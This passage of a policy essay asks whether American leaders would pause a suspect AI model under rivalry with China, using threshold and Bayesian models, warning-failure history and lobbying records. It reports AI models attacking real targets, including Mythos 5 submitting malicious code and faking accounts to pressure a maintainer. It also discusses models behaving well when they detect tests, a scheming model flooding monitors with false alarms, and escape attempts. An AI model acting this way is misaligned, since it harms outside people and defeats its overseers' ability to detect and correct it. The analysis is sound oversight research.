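A lead makes stopping alone much easier. In the model, a country far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both chose the same policy would pause alone if a disaster would be at least about 1.4 times as bad as victory would be good. The country behind would join the pause only if that ratio were above 3.6. Rivalry therefore matters a lot in the model even if leaders fear a catastrophe. An American leader who put the ratio at five would pause alone with that lead, but in an even race would need some assurance that China would pause too.

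### What leaders have said they would do

Amodei has come closest to promising to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But in the same sentence he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. His condition also concerns AI in general, so Anthropic could decide that one model was dangerous, replace it and continue without breaking the promise.

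For now he wants pacing, which he says does not mean halting model training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research. Anthropic's June report, which Goldstein quotes, set demanding conditions for anything stronger than pacing. Several leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. A company with that policy faces a trust dilemma, because it would prefer a joint pause but has not promised to pause alone. Companies have paused for shorter periods without such an agreement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after incidents this summer, then largely restarted it with stronger safeguards.

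Some observers also think that the two governments could reach an understanding. Before President Xi visited Washington in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against ruling the two leaders out either, because concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping slowdown was unlikely but saw an opening to cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University suggested an even smaller step in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), where she thought it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. In the RAND model, that acknowledgment could help each government see that the other also assigns c a high value.

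David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejected the idea in the same article, saying that China had already refused to slow down and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A leader could agree with him and still prefer a joint pause, so his objection is compatible with a trust dilemma. But it implies that the United States should race until someone solves verification.

It is also unclear whether Beijing fears the same thing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, says that Chinese leaders don't see AI as an existential threat. Chinese companies have less computing power, so they think the point at which AI might escape control by improving itself is a long way off. The leaders worry more that someone will use AI to start a movement against the Party. The two governments wouldn't need identical fears to cooperate, because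 c could be high for each for a different reason. But a government that mainly feared dissidents might tighten its control over what chatbots say without restricting the development of more capable models.

### Believing the warning, in time to act on it

Leaders can accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt that a particular model is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that decisions depend on perceived risk, and uses surveys and expert statements to argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. That evidence concerns AI in general, so a member of OpenBrain's committee could agree with all of it and still find the evidence against Agent-4 unconvincing.

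This is not inconsistent, but a series of small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose a company builds ten models in succession, and its leaders judge that each new one carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. If they accept that risk every time, and their estimates are right, the total risk is about 18%. They might have refused an 18% risk presented as a single decision.

The warning also has to arrive early enough for the two countries to arrange a joint pause. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because satellites can detect a large data centre under construction. By the time OpenBrain's safety team has its evidence, the data centres already exist, and satellite images wouldn't show whether the company had stopped using Agent-4. Anthropic's report argues that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms control regimes took decades to build.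 Katzke and Futerman also propose auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. Most of these would reveal more than satellites could, but governments would have to set them up before the crisis.

Abraham and colleagues' model gives another reason to expect trouble in a crisis where leaders have only days or weeks. In a repeated version of their game, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in every round until one of them builds AGI. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries can stay on the slower path if it yields higher returns in the meantime. With the values from the first table, it must yield 0.11 more per round if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is 10%, and 1 more if the chance is 50%. The incentive to defect therefore grows as AGI approaches, which is probably when the most alarming evidence would appear.

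Finally, leaders have to be able to do without the model. OpenBrain's decision is easier than the one Katzke and Futerman describe because the company can return to Agent-3 without giving up on superintelligence. But Katzke and Futerman consider a ban practical partly because no economy yet depends on a superintelligence, and OpenBrain already depends on Agent-4, which makes its decision harder. Acting on a warning about Agent-2 would have been easier for the company, though the safety team would also have had less evidence that anything was wrong.

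## The view that China would be the excuse and not the cause

A chief executive could tell an oversight committee that stopping a suspect model would let China win, and even believe it, but have other reasons to continue. He might mainly want to stay ahead of an American competitor or protect his company's revenue and his own position, or he might not believe the warning. In that case American leaders would probably continue, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect, but they would have done the same without a Chinese rival.

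### Reasons that don't depend on China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025) that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

The companies have obvious commercial reasons to do this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of them competing for market share and investors' money. His main example is Anthropic. When Amodei called for slower development in September, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This suggests that a company can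 be sincerely worried about AI and still put its commercial plans first, though it doesn't show what Amodei would do about a particular dangerous model.

The threshold rule can show how little China might add. Suppose a chief executive rates a catastrophe at 10 units of harm, a Chinese lead at 4 and being overtaken by an American competitor at 2. A pause would have a 60% chance of letting the American competitor overtake, and would add 5% to the chance of a Chinese lead. The American competitor alone would justify carrying on at any risk below 0.6 × 2/10, or 12%. China would raise that threshold by 0.05 × 4/10, or two percentage points. If the chief executive put the risk at 8%, he would carry on with or without China, and he could still say truthfully that a pause would help China. (These numbers are invented too.)

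Officials have less money at stake, but they may not believe in the danger. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events have effectively disproved. An official who believes this has little reason to fear either Agent-4 or a Chinese superintelligence. David Sacks has defined winning the race as the world running on American technology instead of China's. Rivalry with China still matters under that definition, but the prize is closer to market share than to a decisive military advantage.

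### How companies used the race in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by Yi-Ling Liu based on a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the lobbying to 2017. That year the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data. He warned that if America restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors.

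The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI also cited China when they pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

More recently, companies and investors have used China to oppose regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for a national AI plan, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Lobbyists and advertisers have made the same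 argument for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they say would help China gain superiority in AI.

The variety of these requests is the best evidence that China was often an excuse. Fear of Chinese superintelligence doesn't explain why Facebook asked for freedom to develop facial recognition. Politicians have also used the race with China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it when restricting exports of advanced chips, and Trump's officials have cited it when removing restrictions on American companies and promoting American technology abroad.

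But some of the people who promoted the race were worried about catastrophic risks from AI rather than protecting profits. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on such risks, funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

The lobbying record is also limited evidence about a decision like OpenBrain's. It shows what companies tell governments when they want money or lighter rules, but an executive could exaggerate the Chinese threat to a senator and still fear it when deciding whether to shelve a model.

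### What China is trying to build

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues that China isn't running the race that American leaders describe. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) had warned that either talk of a race or an actual race could encourage companies to neglect safety. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes the central claim of Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West describes AI as this kind of contest. He accepts that AI might eventually let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely, but argues that China is not acting as though it expects this.

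In 2025 there was good evidence that China was not racing to build AGI. According to The Wire China, most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the government showed no sign of starting a Manhattan-style project to build it. Its main AI policy, AI+, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and, as Transformer points out, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state-led AGI project would require. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does mention general AI, but only as something China will explore ways to develop.

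Chinese companies have similar priorities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes them competing to make models cheaper to run, attract more users and build the models into phones, cars and robots. VandeHei (2026) likewise found in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials focused on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

Some of this restraint may be involuntary. Brookings notes that American export controls and a shortage of money make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American spending on computing power, so China might hold back even if it wanted to race. The goals of building the most advanced models and spreading AI widely also overlap. Choyleva argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that progress on the first helps with the second, because a capable model that is cheap to run is easier to put into factories and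 machines.

The evidence has become more mixed in 2026, particularly for companies. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, consulted a dozen experts in September and concluded that it was less certain than before that China lacked interest in AGI. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, Z.AI (Zhipu) co-founder Tang Jie told staff in July that the company would spend two years concentrating on AI that can improve itself, and he also promised to spend billions on safety.

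Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) shared the impression that the companies are starting to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. They may also picture AGI differently than Americans do. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI, has found that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, rather than suddenly through advances in software.

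China's government wants to catch up, but its views on superintelligence are less clear. Mint reports that the government was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In September a senior official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, and the foreign ministry dismissed American appeals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Thorbecke noted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the minister of state security, in an essay that month, put threats to social stability first among the dangers of AI and never mentioned human extinction.

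Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much stronger warning. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the difficulties of governing AI globally, that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs observes that the essay does not call for slowing down. A government that took an intelligence explosion seriously would have more reason to fear losing control of AI, but also to fear that the United States would reach one first.

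Chinese companies increasingly want AGI and the government wants them to keep up, but there is still little sign of a national drive for superintelligence. This weakens the American story of a race, though China still matters. Chorzempa describes the Chinese laboratories as fast followers that hope to benefit from American work on alignment and security. A fast follower could be two months behind, like DeepCent, without ever having planned to win, and OpenBrain's committee would still have a close rival to worry about.

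### The cost of ordinary safety rules

If China is the real reason people object to a safety measure, the measure should noticeably shrink America's lead. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated that current safety demands would shrink it by only about 1 or 2% in his late 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

He began with American computing power, which he put at ten times China's and thought gave the United States a lead of one to two years. He then looked at the main safety laws under discussion. These would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

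Alexander estimated the cost of the testing from what two nonprofits spend. He guessed that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo Research, which does similar work, about $15 million. He allowed $25 million for testing at a large company, compared with $25–75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. Testing would add at most about 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested 1% in total. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands likely to come next, such as safety audits by outsiders and chips that report their location.

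If training costs rise by 2%, the same money buys a model 10/1.02, or about 9.8, times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and equal percentage increases in computing power add equal amounts of time, the 2% rise in costs shortens that lead by roughly three to six days.

The estimate could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion about these laws. Alexander accepts that ten measures that each added 10% to the cost of training could tip a close race, because together they would double that cost and cut the American advantage from ten times to five. But he points out that some people who cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules also support selling it advanced chips, which by his account would shrink the American lead far more. Rivalry with China therefore can't fully explain their opposition to the rules.

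Alexander's estimate covers only ordinary regulation. He set pauses aside because most people who propose one want China to stop too. If only the United States paused, shelving its best model for six months would use up a quarter to a half of a lead of one to two years. So a leader who exaggerated the Chinese threat when opposing SB 1047 might reasonably cite it when deciding what to do about Agent-4.

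### An excuse that people believe

The obvious reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a belief can drive decisions even if it began as lobbying. Transformer concedes that many influential people in Washington and Silicon Valley now treat the race as a fact. That belief has also spread well beyond those who profit from it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of the need to beat China.

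Some officials seem to have believed in private, too, that competition with China justified the risks they took. Amadori and colleagues quote a January 2025 Axios report that President Biden's senior staff were unusually blunt in background conversations and explained every risk they took as an effort to keep China from getting ahead. If China had been only a public excuse, they should have talked about it less on background. A conversation with reporters is not completely private, though, and these officials were not deciding what to do about a misaligned model.

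Rendall and colleagues agree that the tech industry promotes the race and that some of its promoters probably believe in it. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Schmidt and Wang helped promote the race in Washington. Schmidt chaired a commission that warned about China's progress in 2021 and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 that America must win "the AI War". Both men evidently think that the fear they helped to spread could affect a decision about safety.

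Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) made a similar prediction about companies. It argued that a close race with Chinese laboratories would push companies to release models faster without prudent safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic was campaigning for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but it was also conceding that companies like itself might become less careful.

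The belief may even be self-fulfilling. Rendall and colleagues worry that China could feel compelled to race if it thinks the United States is racing. Samm Sacks saw a small example at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

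Fear of China can also make a commercial decision easier to defend. OpenBrain's chief executive could hardly ask government officials to risk catastrophe for his company's revenue, but he could ask them to risk it for national security. Suppose that, regardless of China, four of the ten committee members want to continue and four want to stop, while the last two want to stop unless a Chinese rival is close behind. With DeepCent two months behind, the vote is 6–4 to continue. China is an excuse for the first four members, but without a close Chinese rival the committee would vote 6–4 to stop.

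### Evidence that would separate the views

The most direct test would be how leaders responded to a serious warning when the nearest rival was American and China was far behind. If they carried on anyway, they would not have needed China as a reason. If they paused, but similar leaders with similar evidence carried on when China was close, rivalry with China would explain much of the difference. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", but he did not say that OpenAI would pause.

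This test works only if leaders believe that China is far behind, and they might not. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the worry is more psychological than technical, because it persists even though repeated measurements show Chinese models months behind. People point instead to China's electricity supply or its pool of engineers, although neither makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. If she is right, lengthening the lead, as Aschenbrenner recommends, might not make leaders more willing to pause. They could keep citing China indefinitely, whether out of real anxiety or because it was useful.

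Executives' reactions to a pause that covered every American developer would be easier to interpret. Those who mainly feared one another should find it much more acceptable than stopping alone, since no domestic competitor could take advantage. Those who mainly feared China should object to it almost as strongly as to stopping alone. Amodei's stated position is in between, since he wants companies in democracies to slow down together, but by no more than their lead over China. If he means it, a failure to slow down would be due to competition between American companies while that lead lasted, and to China only after it ran out.

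Disbelief is harder to separate from rivalry, because rivalry can cause it. A leader who fears losing to China has a motive to find the evidence against Agent-4 unconvincing, and might then sincerely say that China had nothing to do with the decision.

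## Whether leaders would believe the warning

Leaders might doubt a warning about misalignment even if they had nothing to gain by doubting it, because misbehavior can have several causes. The model may have made a mistake, the test may have been badly built, or the model may have been deliberately pursuing its own aims. A developer can correct a mistake with clearer instructions and can repair a bad test, but may have to scrap a model that has its own aims, perhaps along with the training methods that produced it. An unsure leader would be tempted to try the less drastic remedies first.

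### An attack with several explanations

In July 2026 Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked a real software project during a hacking test at Britain's AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study for the institute by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), examined the causes and found some support for every explanation it considered.

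The test was partly at fault, because Mythos 5 relied on automatic summaries of its earlier work that used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The model also seemed mistaken, since it repeatedly stated that the maintainer was part of the simulation. To check this, the researchers recreated the situation offline, removed the misleading words and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet it carried on with the attack in every run that included all 16. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

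Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", accepting bad arguments for whichever conclusion let it finish its task. They admit that their evidence about how training caused this is indirect. The fault is serious, but less so than Agent-4's plan to subvert its own developer. Two executives could accept these findings and still disagree about whether to retrain or withdraw the model.

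Good results are hard to interpret too. When the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models recognised the exercise as an alignment test much more often, so they may be safer, or may just behave well when they suspect a test. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, Agent-3 seems less dishonest as training goes on, and OpenBrain's researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

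A sceptical official could also cite plenty of published criticism. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals and lists the weaknesses of laboratory tests for it. An artificial scenario may encourage a model to play an evil AI. A test may also show only that a model can scheme when prompted, not that it tends to.

The first explanation of an incident may later be revised. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company at first treated the attack primarily as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later described the models as having resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Leaders with only days to decide might have to act on the first explanation, which in this case gave them more reason to improve security than to doubt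 the model.

### How false alarms affect a leader's estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an alarm should change someone's mind. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an alarm sounds for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous, and 40 of those would set off the alarm. So would 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 230 alarms would be real, so the leader's estimate should rise to about 17%:

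(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

Now suppose that after several false alarms the leader thinks the alarm sounds for 50% of harmless models. It would then sound for 475 of the 950, and the same alarm would raise the estimate to only about 8%:

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.08

A leader with the 12% threshold for stopping from the earlier close-race example would stop using the model at 17% and keep using it at 8%. The leader fears China equally in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from lost confidence in the alarm. With these numbers, the leader stops only if he or she believes the alarm sounds for fewer than about 31% of harmless models.

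The leader's starting point matters as much:

| Estimate before the alarm | After it, if it sounds for 20% of harmless models | After it, if it sounds for 50% of harmless models |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 4% | 2% |
| 3% | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 31% | 15% |

Two committee members who trusted the alarm equally could therefore vote differently without either reasoning badly, because one started at 3% and the other at 5%.

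However, leaders could easily lose too much confidence in an alarm. Even if it sounds for only 20% of harmless models, ten harmless models will produce three or more false alarms about a third of the time. Three false alarms in ten would therefore be weak grounds for raising the estimated false alarm rate to 50%. Some of the alarms may also have been real. If OpenBrain's committee counted the warnings that stopped after the quick fixes as false alarms, it would trust the next warning less without good reason.

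Several alarms together can make up for the weakness of each. Starting from a 5% chance that the model is misaligned, two alarms that each sound for half of harmless models would raise the estimate to just under 12%, and a third would raise it to about 18%. These figures hold only if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. Agent-4's legitimate research on deception could set off several probes at once, and the second and third would then add very little evidence.

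A dangerous model that recognises tests could also make the alarm uninformative by behaving well during them. If the alarm sounded for only 20% of dangerous models, the same rate as for harmless ones, the leader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous would stay at 5% whether or not it sounded.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) uses the same kind of reasoning to help intelligence analysts decide when to alert their superiors. Analysts have to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed attack, so even a fairly unlikely attack can justify an alert if it would be bad enough. When Blum and Paté-Cornell applied their model to Pearl Harbor, they found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was very informative, but American analysts misread it. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024), one analyst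 assumed that the silent aircraft carriers were still in home waters. If an AI model that had been producing suspicious results suddenly stopped, the change could be just as informative and just as easy to misread.

### Why leaders have disbelieved warnings that were right

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) describes briefly, explained the surprise by distinguishing signals from noise. Signals are evidence of the coming attack, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading information around them. The signals are obvious afterwards because people know what to look for. With 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at work, OpenBrain's probes would produce a huge number of readings, most of them from ordinary research. The safety team would have to pick out the few that mattered before a disaster, without the hindsight that investigators would have afterwards.

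The economist Thomas Schelling added in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018) that people do not rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, and by then it is usually too late. They may not even agree on what would make them sure. Copple describes a meeting at which American military planners tried to define an unambiguous warning of war. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they started. She recommends plans that leaders can act on while the warning is still ambiguous. An AI company could do the same by deciding, before anyone knows which model would be affected, which combination of test results would trigger a pause.

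The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they receive, rather than because intelligence services fail to warn them. Stalin had abundant evidence in 1941 that Germany was about to invade, but he thought he could avert an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. An executive who thinks a pause would let China dominate the future could make a similar mistake by treating the pause as the main danger. Betts also argued, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), that reorganising intelligence agencies would not prevent such failures, because the evidence would still be ambiguous. By the same reasoning, better tests would be of limited help to OpenBrain's committee.

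False alarms have misled leaders in practice as well. Copple writes that Egypt held yearly exercises near the Israeli border from the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops each autumn. When Egypt prepared a real attack in October 1973, the analysts took it for another exercise until the day before. If a company's models often behaved oddly, its staff could likewise come to dismiss warning signs, even if the models weren't planning anything. A scheming model could also cause this deliberately by setting off false alarms until people stopped investigating them.

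Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explained why intelligent people can keep a belief despite a lot of contrary evidence. They interpret new information to fit what they already think, which is easier when the information arrives a little at a time. In *AI 2027*, each anomaly in Agent-4's behaviour could be put down to the usual difficulty of understanding AI, and the anomalies look alarming only in combination. An executive who heard about them one by one over several weeks might dismiss them all. The safety team's memo sets them out together, so it should be harder to explain away.

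Jervis also found that governments tend to see their rivals as more united and deliberate than they really are. American leaders could make this error about China and the opposite error about their own model. They might see a new DeepCent release as part of a national plan and Agent-4's sabotage as a series of accidents.

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, another former security official, studied cases in which authorities ignored experts who had predicted disasters. Officials often dismissed a danger because nothing like it had happened before. Sometimes they could not judge the technical evidence, or nobody was clearly responsible for acting on it. All of this could happen at OpenBrain. No AI has taken over a company before, and few committee members could check a probe result themselves, so most would depend on experts who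 disagreed. The company's leaders and the officials might also each expect the other to act.

People can ignore a warning even if they believe it. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its new models properly during tests (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time. They may have believed the employees but cared more about the schedule.

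Most of this research starts from disasters that did happen, so it can't show how often leaders disbelieve a correct warning. When leaders heeded a warning, they may have prevented the disaster, and the case would then be left out. Such research also leaves out the many warnings that deserved doubt. In one of Copple's cases, some leaders did believe the warning. American and British intelligence services warned of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months before the invasion of February 2022, and the United States correctly predicted when it would begin. France and Germany were still surprised, because they had refused to believe that Putin was serious.

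### Catching a model in the act

A failed escape ought to be more convincing than a probe reading. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in a 2024 essay that it still might not persuade a developer to withdraw the model. Suppose a company relies on many AI agents and catches one trying to escape. People who already feared misalignment would see this as confirmation. Others would reply that models do strange things all the time, and that this one might have been imitating a science-fiction story. They could point to the useful work it had done, and to the competitors who would carry on even if the company stopped. The company might then keep using the model after training it not to repeat the behaviour.

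The reactions to the Hugging Face attack in 2026 followed much of this pattern. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, which did not dismiss the danger, listed points a doubter could raise. The models were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards, and it might have set up the test badly. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), the writer Richard Hanania compared judging AI by such incidents to crash-testing cars without seatbelts or airbags and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe.

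Other sceptics questioned the company's motives. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times for *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI was advertising its technology as powerful by calling it dangerous. Shlegeris's imagined company would face the same objection, since any developer that publicised an escape attempt would draw attention to its model's capabilities. The objection is less persuasive inside the company, where executives know whether they are exaggerating.

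Some of the disagreement was about words. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objected to the term "rogue" and blamed faulty reward functions, the rules that score a model's behaviour in training. But faulty rewards also make Agent-4 misaligned, so the danger could be serious even if her explanation is right. The neuroscientist Anil Seth accepted that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to a viral summary that described them as a series of secret civilisations, as reported in Marcus's *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Dramatic language may draw attention to a warning but also give sceptics a reason to reject it.

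The attack was only a partial test of Shlegeris's argument. The agents were trying to do well on a test rather than to free themselves, and none of these commentators had to decide whether to keep a model. OpenAI did have to decide, and it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Its leaders evidently found it easier to believe that something was wrong than Shlegeris's imagined sceptics do, although they could believe it without having to give up the models.

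### What makes disbelief harder to sustain

A leader can blame one incident on a bad test, but that explanation becomes less plausible as incidents accumulate at different companies. Järviniemi and colleagues cite attacks on real targets by models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In their own scenarios, six of the eight models tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider. A determined sceptic could reply that hacking tests have the same weaknesses everywhere.

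That objection doesn't apply to incidents outside laboratories. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew by a factor of only 1.7, so greater interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents might explain some of it. None of the incidents was catastrophic, and many may have been ordinary misbehaviour that wasn't covert.

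In the Bayesian example, a history like this would raise the leader's estimate before any alarm sounded. A leader who started at 10% instead of 5% would reach 15% even with less confidence in the alarm, and would stop. But the same history might also make the leader more afraid of Chinese models, which would raise the threshold for stopping.

Outside investigators can answer the suspicion that a company is exaggerating or hiding something. Britain's AI Security Institute has no model to sell. It had an interest in the result because it ran the test that went wrong, but its researchers acknowledged that test environments needed better security. Anthropic's separate analysis of a similar incident also found that Mythos 5's reasoning favoured the conclusion that its targets were simulations. The institute's researchers are sharing the transcripts with METR for a third review.

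Investigators may find it harder to give such assurance as models improve. Mother Jones reports that the METR team that studied the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, because people could not have read the records in the time available. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Leaders could take this as a reason to doubt the findings or to fear that the real situation was worse.

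Public alarm can make a warning risky to dismiss without making it more credible. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. An executive who expects investigators to read the record has a reason to take the next warning seriously, even if he privately doubts it. Alarm can also produce a backlash. In October, after the outside investigation, Higgins still argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents and that journalists had repeated the industry's story about the agents' power.

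Repeated incidents can make leaders less skeptical only if there is time for several to happen. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thought the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the incidents of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected AI to keep improving extremely quickly. Mother Jones reported that she told readers she was not sure there would be another warning shot "before it's too late".

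## Whether secrecy would keep the warning from those who decide

If leaders never hear a warning, they can't override it, but the suspect model still keeps running. In *AI 2027*, the White House sets up the committee that votes on Agent-4 only after someone leaks the safety team's memo to a newspaper. Earlier in the story, the government makes a leak less likely by requiring, in its contract with OpenBrain, security clearances for everyone who works on the models. The company also sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might talk.

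Chinese espionage is the main reason for this secrecy. Rivalry could therefore keep a dangerous model in use because fewer people would know about the danger, without any leader weighing it against the American lead.

### How American secrecy rules work

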